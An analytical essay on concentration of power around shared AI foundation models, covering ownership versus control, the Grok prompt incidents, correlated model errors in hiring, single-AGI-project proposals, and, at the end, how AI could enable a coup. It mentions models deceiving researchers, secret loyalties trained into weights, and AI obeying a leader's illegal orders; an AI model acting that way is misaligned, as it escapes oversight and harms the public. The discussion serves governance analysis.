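# One AI model behind many products: concentration of power, and separating control from ownership

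## One model behind many products: who owns it and who controls it

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Most people use one through an interface, such as a chatbot, a phone assistant, a coding tool or an agent that carries out tasks on its own. A foundation model that many separate products depend on is a shared model. Whoever decides how it behaves, who may use it and when it goes offline has some control over every one of those products.

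The strength of that hold is open to dispute, since hundreds of competing firms may sell access to the same model. People also disagree about whether the owner of a shared model must also control it. The second question matters most for proposals to have a single project build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Such a project might leave no rival model to switch to, so its defenders need a way to divide authority over the one that exists.

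### How one model serves many products

The products all share the model's weights, the internal numbers that hold what it learned in training. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, explains how training sets them. A developer breaks an enormous body of text or images into small units called tokens, then repeatedly has the model predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights.

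A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training a version is a large one-time expense, while answering each additional request costs very little, so a developer has a strong financial incentive to use the same weights in as many products as it can.

Suppose a travel company wants a booking assistant. It signs up for an API, a connection through which its software sends requests to a developer's model and receives answers. When a customer types a question, the company's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it (be polite, discuss only travel, never promise a refund). The software adds the customer's booking record and sends everything to the developer's data centre. The model writes an answer, which appears on the website under the travel company's logo. Another firm's tax assistant may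 be using the same model at the same moment with a different system prompt.

The travel company can change much of its product. It writes the system prompt, chooses what information to send with each question, connects the model to its booking system, screens the answers and sets the price. It can also send its requests to a rival developer, but it cannot change the model's weights. If training left the model with an unwanted behavior, the company can only write instructions to work around it, and if the developer retires that version, the company has to move to another. The developer decides how the model should behave, usually in a document called a model specification, and can close the company's account.

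Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task or customer, gives the customer somewhat more control. When a developer offers fine-tuning through its API, the customer supplies examples, and the developer trains a variant of the model and keeps it on its own machines. The customer gets a model that behaves differently but still has no copy of it.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, contrasts APIs with model hubs, which are websites that often let anyone download a model's weights and alter a local copy. A travel company that ran its own copy would have to pay for the computers, but it would not need the developer's continued cooperation to keep its assistant working.

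Azoulay and colleagues expect a few incumbents to hold the foundation models and most newcomers to build applications on them through APIs, which could make the model layer a chokepoint for the companies that depend on it. They think secrecy and patents will protect incumbents only briefly, and that the lasting barrier will be access to scarce supporting assets: computing power, the capacity to serve millions of requests, private data, and feedback from a large user base.

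### Siri and Gemini

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction between model and application could seem like a matter of words. When they wrote, most applications had the same owner as the model behind them. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and the model behind it have different owners, and a contract has greatly shifted the boundary between the two.

In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, while Apple's AI features would still run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system. Neither company gave a price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeats an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Another reported figure,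 $5 billion, is one analyst's estimate, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

Apple seems to have much more access to Gemini than an API account would give it. In March, The Information's column *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models. In this process, called distillation, Apple gives the large model tasks, records its answers and reasoning, and trains a small model on them. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) adds that Apple can also edit how Gemini responds, but that Google had tuned the model for chat and coding, which did not always suit Apple's purposes.

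Apple describes the outcome as five foundation models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device and three on servers, with the most capable running on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. At a June press talk covered in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. His colleague Amar Subramanya said that Apple had refined all but the most capable model with outputs from Gemini. It is harder to tell whether Apple also used any of Gemini's weights, because Apple says that all five models grew from a common initial foundation but does not say in that account where the foundation came from.

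So Siri is more than an interface to Gemini. Apple writes the rules for its models, and the ones on its customers' phones would presumably keep working if the partnership ended. Google's leverage comes from the data centres that handle the hardest requests, and from the next generation of models, which Apple would need another teacher model to train. A startup that reaches Gemini through an API has no comparable fallback.

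Google's technology also drives much of Samsung's "Galaxy AI", as RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri* noted, so Apple and Samsung, fierce rivals in smartphones, share an AI supplier. Elon Musk, who has a competing AI company, said that the Apple deal looked like "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google". Whether he is right depends partly on how one measures concentration.

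### Counting concentration at the right layer

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. A market of a hundred apps with 1% each scores 100 × 1² = 100, which is very fragmented.

If all hundred apps call the same model, the app layer still scores 100, but the model layer scores 10,000. The hundred firms may still undercut one another, and a customer who shops around will see plenty of choice. If three models with 50, 30 and 20% of the apps' use replace the single one, the model layer scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for a score of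 3,800.

The real figures are close to that example, at least for spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. The squares of those shares add up to 4,067, equivalent to about two and a half equal firms, and the remaining 5% of the market can add at most 25 points. A year earlier, the same three companies had 40%, 27% and 21%, for a score of at least 2,770.

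The market looks very different when measured by requests. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models, publishes each model maker's share of the text requests it handles. In the week of 19 October 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek led with 26.5%, while OpenAI had 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. The six largest shares give a concentration index of roughly 1,600, equivalent to about six equal firms. Part of the gap arises because cheap models attract many requests but little spending. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending. OpenRouter's customers are also not a typical sample, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

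It also matters who makes the market-share estimates. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and put OpenAI at about 56% of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each investor found that the company it had backed held a little over half the market. The Andreessen Horowitz survey is older and covers a different group of firms, so both estimates could be accurate, but I would not rest an argument on either one alone.

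Market shares also change quickly. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites an OpenRouter analysis of some 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to roughly half by September. Many customers pay both companies. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), a monthly index based on a finance company's records of American business spending, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or about half of the businesses that paid for AI.

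Customers' ability to switch developers is the best reason to doubt that a high concentration index means much power. A developer with 55% of the market whose customers can leave in an afternoon has less power over them than a developer with 30% whose customers cannot. Still, the option to leave protects customers mainly against high prices and poor service. It helps less if access ends overnight, or if the leading developers all adopt the same restriction.

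Market shares can also mislead about who controls a model. DeepSeek releases its weights, so other firms can run its models on their own machines, and DeepSeek may have no control over a request that OpenRouter credits to it. Conversely, a count by brand would credit Siri's requests to Apple and leave out Gemini's part. Rival models can also depend on the same suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach* describes three dominant cloud companies and puts Nvidia's share of AI graphics chips in the early 2020s between 80 and 95%. Market shares also don't show whether one fault would reach every product at once.

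Model developers also compete with their customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that AI labs' own coding agents took $24 billion of the $34 billion market for AI coding tools in 2026. Many of the firms that shared the other $10 billion presumably buy their models from those labs. *An Antimonopoly Approach* considers one remedy called structural separation, which would bar owners of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that rely on it. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a model developer from selling its own coding tools.

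### Ownership and operational control

Different people within a firm can hold ownership and operational control, but counting firms treats each firm as a single actor. Ownership is the legal claim to an asset, including the right to sell it and take its profits. Operational control is the practical power to set a system's rules, run it, grant or refuse access, and stop it.

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, is the classic study of the gap between ownership and control. Berle and Means examined the 200 largest US corporations outside banking, which held nearly half of all non-banking corporate wealth, to find out who could in practice choose each board of directors. In 11% of the companies, a single owner or a compact group held most of the shares. In 23%, a minority holder had working control, and in 21%, someone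 had control through a legal device such as a pyramid of holding companies or non-voting stock (AI companies, including Anthropic, now have special share classes too). In 44% of the companies, with 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder had a large enough stake to control the company, and the managers in effect chose the board that was supposed to supervise them.

Berle and Means worried that once ownership was separated from control, managers answered to nobody in particular. Owners who run a business badly lose their own money, which restrains them. Scattered shareholders bear the losses but can do little about them, while managers have the power and little of their own money at stake, and nothing had replaced the old restraint. Berle and Means hoped that the community would insist on its own claims and that managers would become something like neutral administrators. The public benefit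 corporation is a weak later version of that idea. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

Their count is less certain than it looks. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin rechecked it in 1974 and concluded that they had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the 200 companies and had presumed the rest of their count. The worry still applies if the number is smaller. Taking control of a shared model away from its owners does not by itself give control to anyone else, and the people still running the model may be freer than before.

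In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart define the owner of an asset as whoever holds the residual right of control over it, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. When two firms depend on each other, their contract always leaves something open, because they cannot foresee everything and listing every contingency would cost too much.

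That right affects how much firms invest, even before anyone uses it. The two firms must invest in their relationship before they bargain over whatever the contract left out, and they know that the owner will get its way if the bargaining fails. The firm without the asset therefore expects a worse bargain and invests less. In Grossman and Hart's insurance example, either the company or its agent can own the list of clients. If the company owns it, an agent who leaves cannot take the clients along, and so has less reason to spend effort finding loyal ones. If the agent owns it, the company has less reason to invest in clients it may lose.

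On this view, control can never be fully separated from ownership, because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. Apple and Google can agree on a price and on privacy terms, but their contract may not cover what happens if Google wants to retire the chips that run Siri's largest model, or if Apple finds a use for Gemini's outputs that neither company had imagined.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Grossman and Hart practically define ownership as control, so for them a trust with final authority over a model would be a part-owner, even if it held no shares. Berle and Means described owners who formally had a residual right, the vote for directors, but were too scattered to use it. For a shared model, one therefore has to find out who may decide matters that no agreement covers, and whether that person or body can do so in practice.

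*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. By this definition, an auditor who can only publish a report has no control, and neither does an engineer who could switch a system off but lacks the authority to order it. The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. According to the paper, frontier AI companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators examine the systems and warn of problems, and governments can regulate only within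 their borders.

The definition is demanding but rather one-sided, because it covers the power to halt a model and leaves out the power to direct what the model tells people day to day. Operational control has to include both, since being able to halt a model does not by itself give someone a say in its ordinary answers.

Control can also sit at more than one level. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks whether final authority should belong to the developer of a model or to the organisation that uses it, and proposes dividing it. The developer would decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all, and the organisation, such as a hospital or bank, would decide whether a particular action goes ahead, since it will bear the consequences. Wang is promoting a technical scheme for the second of these decisions, so some enthusiasm for it is to be expected. But the division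 is sensible, and it means that those who can stop the travel company's assistant may not be the same as those who can stop the model underneath.

### The questions to ask of any shared system

Ownership and control come apart into pieces that different people can hold, and the same questions apply to an AI model, a satellite network or a payment system:

1. Who owns the system, takes its profits and may sell it?
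2. Who sets its rules?
3. Who runs it from day to day?
4. Who decides which people and firms get access?
5. Who can stop it, and soon enough to matter?
6. Who can replace the people who do these things?

For Siri, the answer to the first five questions is mostly Apple, though Google owns Gemini and hosts the largest model. The sixth question is about corporate governance rather than technology, and its answer is the two companies' boards and the shareholders who elect them. Berle and Means began with the same relationship between shareholders and boards.

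Another check is whether the arrangement held when someone powerful wanted it to give way, which requires a record of events. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and the same caution applies to a right of access or a power to dismiss a board.

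## How a change or fault in a shared model reaches every product

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its Grok models through several interfaces. Users of the social network X can tag Grok's account and get a public reply, or talk to Grok in a private tab, while businesses reach the models through an API. Twice in 2025, a change to the instructions behind the public replies went badly wrong.

At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone altered the reply bot's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters, such as business software, then got replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the same day, and CNBC reproduced the replies from several accounts, according to CNBC Africa. The answers had changed by the next morning. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized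 and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, but named nobody. Some news reports attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but it appears in one of Grok's replies and not in that statement. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the answers around the clock.

The July failure began at about 11 p.m. on the 7th, when an update to the bot's code restored some old instructions, as xAI explained in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One was not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Another was to match the tone of the post the bot was answering, so extremist posts drew extremist replies, some praising Adolf Hitler. The update ran for 16 hours. xAI then froze the bot's X account, while the private tab kept working, as Gold reported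 for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. xAI later removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

The remedies introduced in May had not prevented this. xAI was updating its published prompts by hand, and the programmer Simon Willison found that their history did not include the "politically correct" instruction. Offensive posts appeared again in March 2026, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

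### Prompts and weights

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a New York Times test of how much xAI's system prompts had changed Grok's political answers. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, adding the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, which ran without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

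So a prompt can give one interface a political slant without affecting another, but it doesn't override everything the model learned in training. In a 12 July post that Maginative quotes, Musk complained that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt. He blamed "garbage" in the foundation model and said the next version should be much better.

Retraining a model changes its weights, and every product that runs on the new weights gets the change. The travel company and the tax firm from the earlier example would both get it, although neither had edited its system prompt. Developers often keep old versions available for a while, so the change may spread over months as customers move to the new one. A secret loyalty trained into the weights would spread the same way.

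A fault could also be much harder to spot than the one in May, which was obvious because strange replies appeared in public under posts about something else. If a model slightly underrates certain job applicants, each employer just sees a plausible shortlist.

### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose ten employers screen applicants with AI tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the tools all use one model in the same way, they make the same mistakes, and the probability is one in ten.

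The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases. A good applicant who applies to all ten employers gets one wrong rejection on average. Independent tools spread those rejections across different people, but with a shared model, one good applicant in ten is rejected by all ten employers and the other nine are not wrongly rejected by any.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in records of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a machine-learning model (not a language model) recommended for or against each applicant. The employers' 1,746 positions shared 555 models, which drew on largely the same games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them. If the decisions had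 been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about one in 6,000 would have got none.

Some of those people may have been poor candidates whom ten independent employers would also have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

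When pymetrics ran 939 of its applicants through 495 models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, so no one was excluded entirely. However, to cut the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply for about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Employers can lose from a shared algorithm too, even when it is more accurate than what they used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate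 still available.

If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Let π be the second firm's independent ranking and σ the first firm's, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π places first and second. If the two rankings are equally accurate, independence is worth

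E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

which is the average advantage of a first choice over a second, counted only when the two rankings disagree about who is best. In many standard models of ranking errors, this quantity is positive.

As the algorithm gradually improves from the human level, a firm whose rival uses it at first does better with its own evaluator, because independence is worth more than a little extra accuracy. Once the algorithm improves just past the point where the two options are equally good, each firm prefers it whatever its rival does, so both adopt it.

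Yet both firms would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators, which neither can bring about alone. At the point of indifference, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. A firm with a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with three candidates, the loss is about 4%. The losses can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. But if the algorithm is far more accurate than the humans, everyone gains from sharing it. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy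 of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The harm to people whom every employer rejects is therefore the more serious worry, but it can also be answered. If the number of jobs is fixed, someone will go without a job whichever tools employers use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's version of the objection, which allows for this. On Creel's account, the excluded can reasonably reject a shared system only if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to other people.

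### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several developers' models looks like such an alternative, but it works only if the models fail on different cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

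Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a question can have one tempting wrong answer that people would also choose. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

That correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as only 1.3. The concentration index therefore counts three equal-sized developers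 as three firms even though their models may do little to correct one another's errors.

Voting among models has a similar problem. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

The important measure for the rejected applicant is how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 science questions, they all got the same 10 wrong, but when the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. These counts are small, and Chen works at a company, KAIKAKU, rather than a university, but the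 pattern also appeared in a test on programming problems.

Chen also shows why correlations between pairs of models can mislead. Suppose the ten employers each use a different model, still with a 10% error rate. Suppose also that 1% of good applicants have some feature that makes every model reject them, and that all other errors are independent. Any two models' errors then have a correlation of only about 0.09. Yet all ten models reject about 1% of good applicants, which is 100 million times the rate if all their errors were independent. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 1%.

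Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same people. Using different models helped applicants, but much less than independent decisions would have.

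In the same simulation, sharing a model had some benefits. When each employer could hire only one person and all used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. Sharing also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send out only a few applications. Employers did best with the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

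Similarity is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored how close the lists were. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Many of the metaphors compared time to a river.

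*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two metaphors about time will look similar next to a product description. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Answers in general scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When they repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Neither team asked people to do the same task, and many people might also have chosen a river.

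This evidence weakens the claim that today's competition protects users from shared errors. It also weakens one objection to a single project, because replacing three similar models with one would lose less independence than the drop from three to one suggests. The loss would still be real, as the difference between 20% and 75% in the hiring simulation indicates.

### What the company behind a product can fix

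Companies that build on a shared model can change its behavior through prompts, fine-tune it, or switch to another model, and each option addresses different faults.

A system prompt works best on tone, topic and style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied, and the neutral business version of Grok suggests that a firm building on a model can avoid the slant of the developer's own chatbot. But a company can write a corrective prompt only for a fault it knows about, and Musk's failed attempt suggests that prompts can't fix some faults, even when the company that owns the model writes them.

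Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes the weights of the customer's variant. It can correct a repeated mistake on a particular task if the customer has enough good examples. But most of the original model remains, and so do many of its errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of the two also handles images and seems to have been adapted from a closely related text model.

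Switching can remove a fault that is specific to one developer, but the customer has to find a model that is really different. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. A buyer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other.

Choosing the right model for each question is also difficult. Chen tested four automatic routers, which are programs that send each request to whichever model seems most likely to answer it well. With 15 models and a mix of fairly easy questions, a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the four tested routers achieved almost none of that gain. One of them, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

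Customers do change developers, as the shifts in market share indicate, and many already pay two at once. But moving a working product between developers is harder than paying for both. A company that moves has to rewrite and retest its prompts, and it can't take along a fine-tuned variant hosted on the old developer's machines. In a survey Menlo Ventures published in mid-2025, only 11% of companies had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider.

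On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software on its servers, and the software overloaded the system that coordinates them. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API all failed, and full service took more than four hours to return, according to OpenAI's report on the incident. Engineers struggled to remove the software because they needed the overloaded system to do it. Products that relied on the API lost access to their models, even though nothing was wrong with the weights.

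If a developer's servers go down, no system prompt can keep a product running, and a fine-tuned variant hosted on those servers fails too. A company needs a second model that it has already tested, or its own copy of a model's weights. The same backup would help if a supplier cut the company off. But even a good backup may not work for everyone at once. If the largest developer failed for a week, its customers would all turn to the same few rivals, which would need enough spare computing power to serve them.

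## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

A customer can keep another developer's model as a backup only while more than one developer trains models. Several proposals would put all frontier AI development in the West into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the idea in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), and reply to critics in the comments on a copy posted to an online forum.

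Hadshar and Davidson call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the initial large-scale training that produces a foundation model. The US government could bring this about by merging the existing developers or by shutting down all but the leader. Mandatory safety tests or a regulator that approves each large training run don't count as centralisation, as long as several developers remain. "Western" mostly means American here, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for a serious developer to emerge outside the US and China.

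Their definition doesn't specify who owns the project or who sells its models. The project could be a government agency, a company or a consortium, and many firms might offer products that run on its one model.

The government might be able to create a single project without buying or seizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A president who reserved the necessary computing power for one project would in effect ban frontier training outside it.

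### The case for one project

Supporters of a single Western AGI project disagree about who should run it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) under US government control. He thought no startup could withstand the espionage to come. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage prefers a civilian "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that would pool resources from many countries and companies.

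Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership, which would not require a single project because a government could own several AI companies without merging them.

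The most familiar argument for merging is that it would reduce racing. A developer that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. A single project couldn't lose them to a Western rival, because it wouldn't have one. Its teams might still compete with each other, but the project's management could tell them all to stop.

That would help most if researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them. A single project could halt training and investigate, whereas each of five competing developers would have to trust the other four to wait. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, William MacAskill also counts extra time to manage such risks as a benefit of monopoly.

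Combining every company's chips could lengthen the West's lead over China, leaving more time for testing. If the lead grew from six months to a year, the project could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. But the merger might also slow development through bureaucracy and lost innovation. One reader in the forum discussion thought it would slow progress massively and considered this the main reason to do it. A supporter can't easily count both the extra speed and the delay as benefits, unless the project moves fast at first and pauses later.

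Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend. If each of n projects has a probability p of producing one, the probability that at least one project does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, one project has a 5% chance of disaster, three have a 14% chance between them, and six have 26%.

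This calculation assumes that the projects fail independently and that one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe. Today's models share errors, which casts doubt on the first assumption, so additional projects would probably add less risk than the formula predicts. The reader defended the second assumption by arguing that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so a safe system built a few months earlier would not help much.

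One author replied that a single responsible developer could also rescue the rest, either by sharing a reliable way to align AI or by producing such strong evidence of danger that every developer changed course. The reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets. The author still expected the responsible developer's influence to prevail for the next few years, but accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

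### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a plan for a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive access according to what they contribute. (He also notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.)

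The partnership would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building a large computing cluster and training one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would repeat the process with each new generation of chips. Chipmakers would then sell it their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps sell them only to it. Private developers could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but they would have to join it to work at the frontier.

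Belfield ranks the allied project against private projects and a purely American government project on seven criteria. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse. It comes second to the American project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

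He expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies and companies could object and, if that failed, withdraw. He thinks the need to keep them in the project would force more open debate than there was in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But the US shut Britain and Canada out of that programme's decisions, though both had contributed research and scientists, and denied them the bomb after the war. An ally that helped to build AGI might fear the same treatment. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

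Belfield acknowledges that going from about four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further. He defends this by arguing that rising costs have already limited frontier training to a few very rich companies. His proposal assumes that progress will keep requiring much more computing power, and he says the case for the plan would be far weaker if better algorithms reduced that need.

### What the West would lose

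Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because power would become more concentrated without competing projects.

Engineers at a rival developer can recognise a misleading claim about a model and have a reason to expose it. After a merger, they would work for the organisation they might have exposed, and few people outside it would have their expertise.

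The project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Developers now release them partly because a customer who can't get a good model from one company will go to another. A monopolist would still want revenue, and one reader expected it to charge very high prices. One author replied that it could earn revenue from weaker models and keep the strongest ones to extend its lead. The rest of the world would then have to compete with the project and defend against it using weaker models.

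The government would probably also become more closely involved, because a president with limited time can give more attention to one project than to each of several. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and no supplier would be independent enough to refuse the government.

Hadshar and Davidson mention one case in which a merger might spread power more widely. If several American projects would otherwise enable the US to dominate the world, a slow merged project might let China keep some power. This depends on several conditions, and they give it little weight.

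### How AI could help a small group seize power

Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways that AI surpassing human experts could remove this obstacle.

A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only that leader, and this could start without a plot. For example, an army might buy robots in a hurry during an international crisis and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody settles which should prevail when they conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

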